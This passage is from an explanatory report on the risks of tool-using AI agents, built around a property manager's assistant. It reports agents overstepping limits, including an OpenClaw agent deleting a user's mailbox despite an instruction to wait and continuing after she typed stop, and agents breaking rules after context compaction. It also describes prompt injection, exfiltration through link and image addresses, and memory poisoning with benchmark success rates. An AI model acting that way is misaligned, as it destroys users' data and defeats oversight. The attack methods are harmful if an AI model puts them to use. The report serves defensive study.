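The 19.2% can't be used directly in the formula, because it is a rate per run and a run may contain many calls. If each run had twenty calls with equal and independent chances of going wrong, the rate per call would be about 1%, ten times the invented figure. But the researchers built their tasks around situations in which agents had gone wrong before, so ordinary office work probably goes wrong less often. Many oversteps also did no direct harm. However, the researchers may have missed some oversteps, because they counted only those they had listed in advance and stopped each run after 35 turns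 or about five minutes. Payments still rank above searches if the two tools have similar error rates, because a higher rate multiplies both results.

### Where the formula misleads

The average loss doesn't show how severe a rare error could be. With 100 payments a year and an independent 0.1% chance of error in each, there is about a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong payment in a year. The expected loss of $2,000 is therefore an average over roughly nine years with no loss and one with a loss of $20,000. A small firm could absorb ten wrong searches at $5 each, but a $20,000 loss might close it. An insurer with thousands of clients could go by the average, but the manager has only one bank account, so the maximum completed effect is a better guide to whether her business would survive a bad year.

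Errors also tend to cluster. If the notes hold the wrong account number for the plumber, every payment to him goes wrong until someone notices. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest something similar. They ran each of 30 tasks three times with each combination of model, effort and harness. If every run had carried an independent 19.2% chance of an overstep, about 47% of these sets of three would have contained at least one, but only 24.3% did. This is probably because some situations repeatedly led the same agents to overstep, while other situations never did. An agent's clean record on last month's repairs is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle its first tenant dispute.

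The gate's 80% catch rate can be misleading in a similar way. Suppose half of all wrong payments cost $1,000 and half cost $39,000, which keeps the average at $20,000. If the manager catches every small one but only 60% of the large ones, perhaps because serious fraudsters prepare their invoices more carefully, she still catches 80% overall. But the expected harm is $780 a year, almost double the $400 in the table. Multiplying the averages works only if large errors are as easy to catch as small ones.

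Finally, the formula treats each tool separately, although one tool can raise another's risk. If one in a hundred wrong searches returned a fraudster's bank details and led to a wrong payment of $20,000, ten wrong searches a year would add $2,000 to the expected harm, forty times the cost listed for searching in the table. The loss would appear on the bank statement as a payment, so a manager who looked only there might tighten the payment tool and leave the search tool unchanged.

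### Seven tools, several verdicts

Organisations with hundreds of agents can't estimate four numbers for every tool, so some publish risk tiers instead. *Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guide to AI agents, has three tiers. Low-risk systems do things like searching and summarising harmless data. Moderate-risk systems analyse internal business data or use tools in a limited way within set workflows. A system is high-risk if it handles sensitive data, works across the main record systems without human oversight, or can do things that are hard to reverse. High-risk systems need human oversight, an annual review and a tested kill switch.

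The Stanford levels overlap. A system qualifies for a level if it has any one of its listed features, so a read-only assistant with access to medical records fits both Low and High. A cautious reader would choose the higher level.

Amazon Web Services has a scoping matrix with four steps:

1. *No agency*: a person starts each operation, and the system only reads, along a fixed path.
2. *Prescribed agency*: a person must approve every action.
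3. *Supervised agency*: the system works alone once a person has started it.
4. *Full agency*: the system starts its own work.

In *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published on the site of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Huang (2025) objects that this scale merges what an agent may do to data with how independently it works. He gives the example of an agent that monitors payments all day for fraud and can only raise an alert. It is read-only, like agents at the first step, but it starts its own investigations, like those at the fourth. He also rejects the label "no agency" because even a read-only agent chooses which records to look up and combine, which can expose private information.

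Huang proposes a grid that scores risk by multiplying access by autonomy. Read-only access counts as 1, write-only as 2, and both together as 3, while low, medium and high autonomy count as 1, 2 and 3. Scoring access and autonomy separately is an improvement, but the results don't always match Huang's own judgement. A fraud monitor with read-only access and high autonomy scores 3 (1 × 3), and a write-only agent that needs human approval scores 2 (2 × 1). Yet Huang considers the fraud monitor less risky because it can't change anything.

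The Model Context Protocol takes a third approach and labels individual tools. In a post on these "tool annotations", its maintainers (2026) list four yes-or-no hints about risk, which a tool's author may set or leave out.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | It may delete or overwrite, as well as add | True |
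| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside people, sites or services | True |

By default, a client (the program that connects the agent to the tool's server) should assume that an unlabelled tool can destroy things, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. The hint about repetition covers a risk that the seven factors don't. If the connection fails while the assistant is paying the plumber, trying again may pay him twice, whereas repeating a command to unlock a door has no further effect.

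However, a server could falsely label a tool as read-only when it actually deletes files. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) therefore states that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an annotation it couldn't trust. The maintainers answer that annotations can help a client decide when to ask for confirmation, but that guarantees must come from measures such as sandboxes and network controls. The protocol also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

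The table below applies all of these schemes to the manager's tools, assuming that she starts each job and the assistant then works without confirmations. Stanford, Amazon and Huang rate whole systems, so using their schemes to rate single tools goes beyond their intended use. Some entries are judgement calls, and the last column shows what an honest author might declare.

| Tool | Stanford | Scoping matrix | Huang, out of 9 | Annotations |
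|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Low | 1 or 3 | 3 | Read-only, open world |
| Mailbox reader | High | 1 or 3 | 3 | Read-only, open world |
| Notes | Moderate | 3 | 9 | Destructive, closed |
| Script runner | High | 3 | 9 | Destructive, open world |
| Message sender | High | 3 | 6 | Additive, open world |
| Payments | High | 3 | 6 | Additive, open world |
| Door control | High | 3 | 6 | Additive, closed, repeatable |

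The two reading tools show the problem Huang identified. They belong at step 1 by what they can do, but at step 3 by how freely they run. Only the Stanford levels distinguish the mailbox from the open web, because only they factor in how sensitive the data is.

The notes are rated least consistently. Stanford would probably put them in the middle, but Huang's score ranks them above the bank account, 9 to 6, simply because the notes tool both reads and writes while the payment tool only writes. The score leaves out stakes, which Huang lists as a separate consideration. The high rating may still happen to be useful, since notes are easy to corrupt and hard to check.

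Door control has the mildest annotations of the five tools that can change anything. Unlocking a door deletes nothing, is safe to repeat and involves only the office's own locks. Model Context Protocol documentation contrasts destructive updates only with additive ones, so a payment doesn't count as destructive either, because it adds a transaction. A client that warned the manager only before destructive calls would warn them before an edit to the notes, but not before the assistant emptied the account or opened every flat. Stanford's list of actions that need human approval includes spending, deletions and external messages, but not physical actions.

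These ratings barely account for exposure to untrusted content. The open-world hint comes closest, and the Model Context Protocol's maintainers suggest that clients check the output of open-world tools for planted text. They add that the protocol's annotations can't show whether an email search tool is safe, because that depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

The manager can't resolve these disagreements by using the highest rating each tool received. Six of her seven tools, all except web search, would be in at least one source's top tier, so she still wouldn't know which to restrict first.

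## How much harm can an agent do if it can only read?

Limiting an agent to read-only tools removes some risks but not all. If the property manager disconnected everything except web search and the mailbox reader, her assistant couldn't empty the bank account, delete the tenancy records or unlock a door. Many people regard read-only access as safe, and most rating schemes for agents put it at or near the lowest level of risk.

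An agent with read-only access to a mailbox can still harm the people whose messages are in it. It can disclose private data in an answer or a log, and text written by a stranger can manipulate it. When it fetches a web page, it also sends information out, so the fetch is effectively a hidden write.

### Disclosure

Anything the mailbox reader returns can appear in the assistant's answer. Suppose the manager asks for a summary of the boiler problem that she can forward to the owner of flat 12. The assistant finds an email from the tenant saying he lost his job after an illness, and includes this as background. If she forwards the summary without reading it closely, the owner learns about the tenant's health, even though nobody attacked the assistant and no tool changed anything.

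Reading an email also creates copies of it. Unless the model runs on the office's own computer, the harness sends the email to the company that runs the model. The harness may also keep a log, which overseers have good reasons to want. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends recording tool calls and the resources an agent accessed. If the log also stores what each call returned, it gradually fills with copies of emails. More people may be able to read the log than the mailbox, and the log may have no deletion date.

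No one can reverse a disclosure. People can change a leaked password or get a new bank account number, but they can't replace their medical history.

### Manipulation

A model processes its whole context, including any email from a stranger, as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) argues that models can't reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much weight it deserves. Harnesses mark which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to give the user priority. But the marks are also tokens, and the training reduces the chance that a model will obey instructions in the email but doesn't eliminate it.

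Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent safeguard. A blanket rule against following instructions in emails wouldn't work either, because much of the assistant's job is handling requests in emails, such as a plumber's message that someone must be at home at nine.

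An injection can't make the assistant pay anyone if the assistant has no payment tool, but it can change what the assistant looks up next and what it tells the manager. If the assistant falsely reports that the plumber has a new account number, she may send the money to a fraudster herself. The planted text doesn't have to contain an instruction, since a page of invented reviews could put a dishonest contractor at the top of her shortlist. If the assistant also kept notes, the false claim could carry over into later sessions.

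### The hidden write

To fetch a web page, a program sends the page's address to the computer that hosts the site, and whoever runs the site can record that address. An address can carry extra text, which is how a search engine receives a query. If a malicious email gets the assistant to open an address that contains a tenant's bank details, the site's owner receives those details with the request, even if the page doesn't exist.

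A read-only agent can cause harm even without an attacker. An assistant that searches for a tenant's full name and the word "bankruptcy" discloses information about him to the search company. Some sites also treat opening a link as agreement, so an agent that opens one from an email may confirm a subscription or accept a quote.

An agent may not even need a web tool to leak private data. Willison points out that a request to load an image can carry stolen information, and so can a link that the user clicks. If the assistant's answer includes an image from the web and the chat program loads images automatically, the program sends the image's address, including any private data the model put in it, to the site that hosts the image. If the agent found that data by searching the user's mailbox, the record of tool calls would show only the search.

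Researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that an attacker could use instructions hidden in content to take company data out of Copilot without the user doing anything.

Willison lists the Copilot leak with 16 similar ones, dating back to April 2023, in products from companies including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which the data left. After such a fix, the model may still follow the planted instructions, but it can't send out what it finds. Vendors can do this only for products whose outgoing routes they control, so they can't do it for someone who, like the property manager, has connected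 her own mix of tools. Willison advises such users never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta".

### How often injections succeed

The success rate of an injection depends on the model, the agent's task, and any extra safeguards. It also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether they can revise a failed attack, so a percentage reported without these conditions means very little.

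Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, gives separate figures for different settings. They come from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, all written by people for public competitions and already successful against more than one model. The attacks try to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Anthropic switched off its safeguards against injection but left on its general filters for dangerous requests. In coding tasks, those filters sent about half the runs to an older model.

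The attacks in that benchmark are fixed. Anthropic has also tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, against attackers that adapt. VentureBeat reported the February results for Opus 4.6. For web browsing, Anthropic has published rates with and without safeguards for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5.

| Setting | Model | Attempts per target | Injection safeguards | Attacker adapts | Success rate |
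|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls | Fable 5.1 | 15 | Off | No | 0.0% |
| Coding | Fable 5.1 | 15 | Off | No | 0.3% |
| Computer use | Fable 5.1 | 15 | Off | No | 4.1% |
| Coding | Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | Yes | 0% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 1 | Off | Yes | 17.8% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 200 | Off | Yes | 78.6% |
| Computer use | Opus 4.6 | 200 | On | Yes | 57.1% |
| Browsing | Opus 4.5 | 100 | Off | Yes | 8.0% of attacks |
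| Browsing | Opus 4.5 | 100 | On | Yes | 1.4% of attacks |

"Computer use" here means operating a computer through its screen, as a person would. Both models that have figures for this setting are weakest in it. Some of the fall from 78.6% to 4.1% in seven months is probably progress, but the tests also differed. Opus 4.6 faced an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts, while Fable 5.1 faced fixed attacks with 15. The Fable 5.1 figures also rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs.

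More recent models have also resisted prompt injection well while browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. For coding, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

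Other developers have published less. When VentureBeat compared safety documents, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave only one injection score, for known attacks that arrived through connectors to other services, and Google had published no injection test for Gemini 3. Cross reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in content the model reads. The indirect figure matters more for an assistant that reads a mailbox, and it implies that almost 3% of such attacks got through. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

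Tests that cover many developers show how much the choice of model matters. Gray Swan publishes results for each model in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data, and gets its attacks from public competitions. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the rate of successful injection within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, to 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

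Academic benchmarks also find substantial rates of compromise. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models without defences. A language model that reviewed the records classified 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while a simpler automatic check found 15.4%.

The same model can score differently when the test changes. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. After Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. The published rates are best read as results for the particular attacks tested, since nobody knows what future attackers will try.

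### Low rates and many attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

**1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least. If attempts are independent, an attacker facing a 0.5% success rate has a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 92% chance in 500. At 8.5%, the chance is 74% in just 15 attempts.

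These attackers could see the whole conversation and watch how the agent reacted, which a stranger writing to the property manager couldn't do. But a stranger can practise elsewhere, and attacks that had beaten the most robust models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

Attempts on the same target aren't independent. If attempts against Opus 4.6 had been, a 17.8% chance of success per attempt would have made at least one success in 200 practically certain. The measured rate was 78.6%, presumably because some tasks resisted everything the attacker tried. The formula therefore exaggerates what repetition alone can achieve. It also leaves out learning, which helps the attacker.

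Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which persistent attackers succeeded more often than off-the-shelf attacks. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used a training system they called PIPETTE to teach small models to check, before each action, whether the action served the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks had already worked on them against an unprotected model, so the difference may not be due to rewriting alone.

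The same researchers found that training on more attacks can give a worse defence. One automated attack tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and another produced 4,282. The researchers retrained a model on each collection and tested it with new attacks. These succeeded on up to 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) against the model trained on the larger collection, compared with 11 (27.5%) against the other. The sample is small, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern. The researchers suspect that the tools had mostly reworded a few tricks. A vendor's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different those attacks were.

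OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models score too well on common robustness tests for the tests to reveal much. OpenAI has trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses.

An attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each assistant had an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. The attacker loses almost nothing if the other 999 attempts fail. The manager may accept a 0.1% chance per malicious email if she receives two a year and her mailbox contains little of value, but that risk is less acceptable if she receives two a day.

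### Cameras, microphones and screens

NIST also lists voice and screens among an agent's sensors. Suppose the manager connects the camera in an entrance hall so that her assistant can tell her when a contractor arrives. The camera changes nothing in the building, but it collects data about visitors who, unlike tenants who email the office, have not chosen what to share and may not know that an AI system is watching.

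The assistant also can't limit the camera to what the task requires. It can search the mailbox for messages about a boiler, but footage of the plumber includes everyone else who came through the door. A microphone records both sides of a call even if only the manager agreed to it, which is illegal in some places. Screen capture picks up whatever is open, such as a tenant's bank statement or a private message from the manager's sister.

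An agent may make old equipment more intrusive. If an apartment building's hall camera has been recording for years, tenants have had some privacy because nobody had time to watch all the footage. An agent that can search the footage could work out when each tenant leaves for work and who stays overnight. A burglar or a jealous former partner would find that record useful, and the building manager may have created it without meaning to.

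An agent can also be misled through its sensors. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the boundary between trusted instructions and outside data as a blind spot where attackers can hide commands, and the inputs it discusses include images and audio. A notice taped to a wall could therefore inject commands into an assistant that reads camera images. This may partly explain the high success rates of injection attacks in computer use, where the agent reads a picture that shows genuine buttons and a stranger's text side by side, though the published rates don't establish the cause.

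False sensor data can mislead the assistant without containing any instructions. Someone could put a wet cloth on a damp sensor, hold a photograph up to a camera, or imitate a tenant's voice on the phone. The assistant might then reasonably report that flat 12 has a leak and the tenant wants a plumber let in. A filter for injected instructions wouldn't catch this, so the manager would do better to check with an independent source, for instance by calling the tenant on a number she already has.

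### Limits on sources, data and outgoing addresses

The manager can reduce these risks without relying on the model to recognise a trick. If she restricted the assistant to her regular suppliers' websites, fewer strangers could put text in front of it. The protection would be limited, because a supplier's site may carry reviews that anyone can write. She also can't block messages from strangers, since some of them want to rent a flat.

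The usual alternative is to filter out suspicious content, and NIST mentions filtering search results as a way to reduce the risk of injection. Filters can also keep an agent from finishing its work. In one test that Help Net Security describes, a detection tool called PromptGuard blocked slightly more attacks than PIPETTE did. But PromptGuard discards the entire email or document when it flags one, and the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks while under attack. In the manager's office, it could discard a tenant's genuine repair request along with the planted text.

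Filters also miss some attacks. Willison notes that vendors often advertise catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Such a product would let through 50 of every thousand malicious emails, though the model might still resist most of those. Anthropic's coding product checks incoming content for injections and also checks outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both checks.

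Limiting the data an agent can reach reduces what an attacker gains from an injection, though it doesn't make the injection less likely to succeed. Suppose the mailbox holds 20,000 messages and the boiler job needs only the twelve that the tenant and the plumber sent this month. If the mail service returns only those twelve, an assistant under an attacker's influence can't leak any others. The limit would also prevent some ordinary mistakes, such as including another tenant's arrears in a summary. The mail service or the harness has to enforce it, because the model may not follow a written instruction to read only relevant messages. However, the assistant would miss last year's email in which the plumber said the boiler needed replacing.

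Restricting which addresses an agent can contact guards against data leaks through read requests, even when a prompt injection has succeeded. The harness can block requests to sites that aren't on an approved list, and the chat program can block images from those sites. The list needs to be chosen carefully because an attacker with an account on an approved site may be able to collect data there.

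A fixed list is less practical for web search, which people use to find sites they don't already know. The manager could instead let the assistant open only the addresses that the search engine returns. The assistant would then have little opportunity to leak a bank account number in an address it wrote itself, although its search queries would still leave the office.

Even with these limits, the assistant can give the manager a false answer. If someone has broken into the plumber's email account, one of the twelve permitted messages may contain a fraudster's bank details. The assistant will report them accurately, and the manager will have to decide whether to call the plumber before she pays.

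## What does a memory that lasts between tasks add to the risk?

The manager can question false bank details if the assistant reports them while the email is still at hand. But if the assistant saves them in its notes, it can repeat them weeks later with nothing to show that a stranger supplied them. Security researchers call this *memory poisoning*. Memory can also fail without an attacker. True entries go out of date, private ones turn up in the wrong task, and instructions disappear when the harness shortens a long session.

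### Four kinds of memory

| Kind of memory | Who can write to it | Who reads it | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context of one session | The user, and anyone whose text a tool brings in | The model, at every step | Until the session ends or the harness condenses it |
| The agent's own notes | The agent, often using text it has read | The agent, in later sessions | Until someone deletes or overwrites it |
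| Searchable document store | Anyone who can add a document | The agent, when a search finds a match | Until someone removes the document |
| Memory shared between users or agents | Every user or agent with write access | Every user or agent connected to it | Often longer than the job or person it came from |

Only the assistant writes to its notes, but it writes down what it reads, so anyone who can email the office has some influence over the notes. Sharing the notes between assistants widens that influence. If the manager set up a second assistant for lettings and gave both the same notes, an email that fooled one could mislead the other. *MemPoison* (2026) reports tests of ten agents without defences, in which poisoned memories moved 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal. Entries that arrived through a tool or another agent did more damage than entries from the user.

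Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways an agent comes to save something:

- Some text tells it to remember a fact.
- It has a standing instruction to save useful information, and it judges that something qualifies.
- The harness condenses a long session and stores the summary.
- The agent turns a finished job into a procedure it can reuse.

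A false procedure can do more harm than a false fact because the agent carries out its steps. Hermes, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, also revises its procedures after using them. It treats any step that ran without an error as sound, so a planted step can become more firmly established each time it runs.

Agents also differ in how they read their memories. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually seem to load a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation, according to *PersistBench* (2026), which relies on system prompts extracted by outsiders. Other agents search their memory when they need something. An agent that loads everything doesn't need to know what to look for, but it also brings each entry into unrelated tasks.

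### A false account number

On 3 March, a fraudster emails the property office from an address one letter different from the plumber's. The email includes a plausible quote and says the firm has changed banks, but it contains no instructions for the assistant. The manager asks the assistant to go through the week's quotes. Because she once told it to save useful facts about contractors, it adds "Plumber's account number ends 4471" to its notes. The note leaves out the sender's address and the fact that the number is new.

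When the session ends, the email drops out of the assistant's context. On 9 April the real plumber sends his invoice for the boiler, and the manager tells the assistant to pay it. The assistant finds the account number in its notes and sends the money to the fraudster.

The invoice is genuine, the amount is correct and the manager asked the agent to pay it. A filter that checked that day's email for injections would find nothing wrong. She learns of the fraud when the plumber asks for his money, and by then the agent may have paid another of his invoices to the same account.

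### How often planted memories work

This fraud succeeds only if the assistant saves the false number, retrieves it later and acts on it. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured all three steps in six models. The attacker controlled one document that the user asked the assistant to process. They couldn't see or edit the memory, and they took no part in the later conversation. Each attack tried to plant one false memory about the user. The researchers used an automated search to find wording that worked across many documents.

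Models varied widely in how often they saved these memories. When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 91.5% of the entries meant to influence later actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. But Claude saved 64.2% of the false entries about the user's preferences and beliefs.

Some systems use a separate program to decide what to save. With GPT-5.4, that program saved 61.5% of the entries aimed at actions. In later tasks on a related subject, the system retrieved 98% of planted memories, and the model acted on 83% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives an attack about a 50% chance of success. Across the six models, this combined rate ranged from 3% to 66% for related tasks and was at most 5% for unrelated ones.

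Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 of their successful attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Each product saved the false memory in 24 cases. Because these attacks had already worked, the test shows that the method works on real products but not how often a new attack would succeed.

They then tested defences that give the model extra instructions. A simple warning against saving memories from outside content barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of the false preferences and beliefs. An automatically refined warning cut that to 1.2%. The refined warning also cut the rate for another model, Kimi K2.6, to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% when the attack could adapt to the new wording. None of the instruction-based defences protected all six models against adaptive attacks.

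Dash and colleagues ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and Hermes, two agents with lasting memory, using the same language model in both. Here too, the attacker could only plant text in material the agent would read. The plumber's false account number resembles one of their six types of attack, a plain false statement with no command in it. OpenClaw saved 8.3% of these statements and later acted on 5.9% of those it saved, so about 0.5% of the attacks worked. Hermes saved 64.5% and acted on 42.1% of those, so about 27% worked.

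The gap exists because Hermes saves information more readily and loads its saved memories into every session, while OpenClaw retrieves its own only when it runs a search. A manager who wants an assistant that remembers her contractors without reminders would probably prefer Hermes, but Hermes is much easier to poison.

Existing injection filters miss many of these attacks. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84% of attacks with an obvious pattern, such as an explicit command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary information. Even after retraining on memory attacks, no filter caught more than 47% of the ordinary-looking ones. These results come from one open model, GPT-OSS-120B, and other models might resist the attacks better.

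### True entries that do harm

With a lasting memory, the assistant can act on a note that was accurate when written but is now out of date. Suppose it notes in May that flat 7 is empty. In June a new tenant moves in, and in July the assistant uses the note to decide that a contractor can let himself in. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests of memory systems that only add entries. After earlier facts had reversed, agents with these systems did worse than agents with no memory. Systems that withdrew contradicted entries stayed accurate.

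An entry can also be true and current but belong to a different task. The assistant might record that a tenant lost his job after an illness so that the manager can agree to a later rent date. When the tenant moves out and asks for a reference, the assistant might mention the illness to his next landlord.

CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark, tests for this kind of leak without involving an attacker. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that the benchmark gives a model a user's stored memories and a task, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord, and specifies which personal details are appropriate to share for that task. Leading models broke these rules at rates of up to 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). That is the top of the range, so it doesn't show how a typical model behaves. *Privacy Collapse* adds that further training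 meant to make a model more helpful can make it worse at telling which memories to withhold.

### Instructions lost when the context is condensed

A model's context has a maximum length. When a session nears that limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called *context compaction*. If the summary leaves out one of the user's instructions, the agent carries on without it.

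Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, believes this is what happened to her in February 2026. She asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her mailbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. In a screenshot described by Willison (2026), she asks at 6:00 pm what is going on, then types "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 while the agent continues. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

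The same workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small test mailbox. Yue says her real mailbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. This is a plausible inference, but she doesn't quote a summary with the instruction missing. In a reply on X that Windows Central quotes, she added that she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but might have missed something and hadn't yet worked that part out. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she told it to stop, since she sent those messages later.

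*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation with a different model. The agent made no unapproved deletions in 100 sessions before compaction, but made them in 30 of the 100 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction to wait. The instruction was missing from 75 summaries, so an agent that had lost it still often made no unapproved deletions. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with such deletions from 30 to 13. The experiment shows that compaction can cause this kind of accident, but not that it caused Yue's.

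Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar effect across seven models. None of them broke a rule while its full text was in the context, but they broke it in 30% of runs after compaction. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. They rose by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, which models often follow without being told. The property manager's rule about asking before paying a new contractor is one of the more fragile, organisation-specific rules. An attacker can also plant text instructing the summarising model to leave a rule out.

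More capable models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave leading models long programming jobs with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. Yet for the two models with the largest contexts, compacting more often had little effect on how well they did the work. A developer who checks only whether the agent finishes its job could easily miss that it has lost some of its rules.

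The most direct remedy is to store the rules separately and add them back after each compaction. This eliminated violations in Chen's main tests, and Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions this way, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction. But a model can still break a rule that is in its context, as happened in 13 of the 100 sessions where the researchers had repeated the instruction. After the accident, Yue's agent told her it had saved a hard rule to its memory requiring approval. A read-only credential would have been more reliable, because the mail service would have rejected every deletion regardless of what the agent remembered.

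### Defences for stored memories

Research on protecting long-term memory is at an early stage. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) reports few dedicated defences against poisoning. In *CAGE-1*, Sure (2026) recommends that companies limit the scope and lifetime of each memory, record its source and ensure that it can be withdrawn. The proposals are sensible, but Sure reports no experiment showing how well they work.

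The harness can store each note with its source. The plumber's entry would then show that the account number came from an email on 3 March, from an address the office had never dealt with. Without such a record, qualifications tend to disappear when software merges notes. "The tenant says the plumber may take the spare key" can become "the plumber may take the spare key". Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found this loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. The loss led to unauthorised actions, which stopped when each memory was stored with a label showing how much authority its source had.

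The harness has to create the label itself. In another study they cite, one planted line of text defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. Labels can also be too strict. If a summary takes the lowest trust level of anything in it, one email from a stranger makes the whole summary untrusted. A label also shows only where a claim came from, so it wouldn't expose a false number that a hacker sent from the plumber's real account.

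Dash and colleagues point out that agents typically save whatever the model chooses, without any check. The manager could approve each note before it is saved, but "Plumber's account number ends 4471" looks harmless unless its source appears beside it. She would also soon tire of approving notes about boiler models and parking. It makes more sense to review only notes that could later direct a payment, open a door or reveal something personal, and to narrow the standing instruction so that the assistant saves less.

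If notes had expired after 30 days, the false account number would have disappeared a week before the payment on 9 April. A payment for an invoice in mid-March would still have gone to the fraudster. Expiry works better for facts that change, such as which flats are empty. For a fact that stays true, such as a tenant's need for step-free access, expiry only means that someone has to supply it again.

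Memory can be separated by user and task. The assistant could keep notes on rent arrears apart from those it uses for references, so that it doesn't reveal a tenant's illness to his next landlord. Separation would do little against the false bank details, because the assistant saved and used them while dealing with the same contractor. In Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment, too, planted memories had most of their effect in related tasks, and a memory system has to share memories between related tasks to be useful.

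Deleting a line from the notes may not delete the information, because the assistant may already have copied it into a summary, a saved procedure or another agent's memory. A record of origin helps the manager trace those copies. Even removing text from a session may not remove its influence immediately, because some servers store a model's intermediate calculations to avoid repeating them. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests on seven families of open models in which calculations left over from abandoned steps changed 25 of 63 decisions, although the text itself was gone. Rebuilding the stored calculations fixed every case.

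### Is writing a note an action?

NIST's taxonomy classes memory as reasoning, which fits a scratchpad better than notes that last between tasks. The false account number got into the agent's notes from a stranger's email, and the agent later used it in a bank transfer. An overseer who treated the notes as internal thought, on the view that memory is part of the agent and a note changes nothing outside it, would have missed the step that made the fraud possible.

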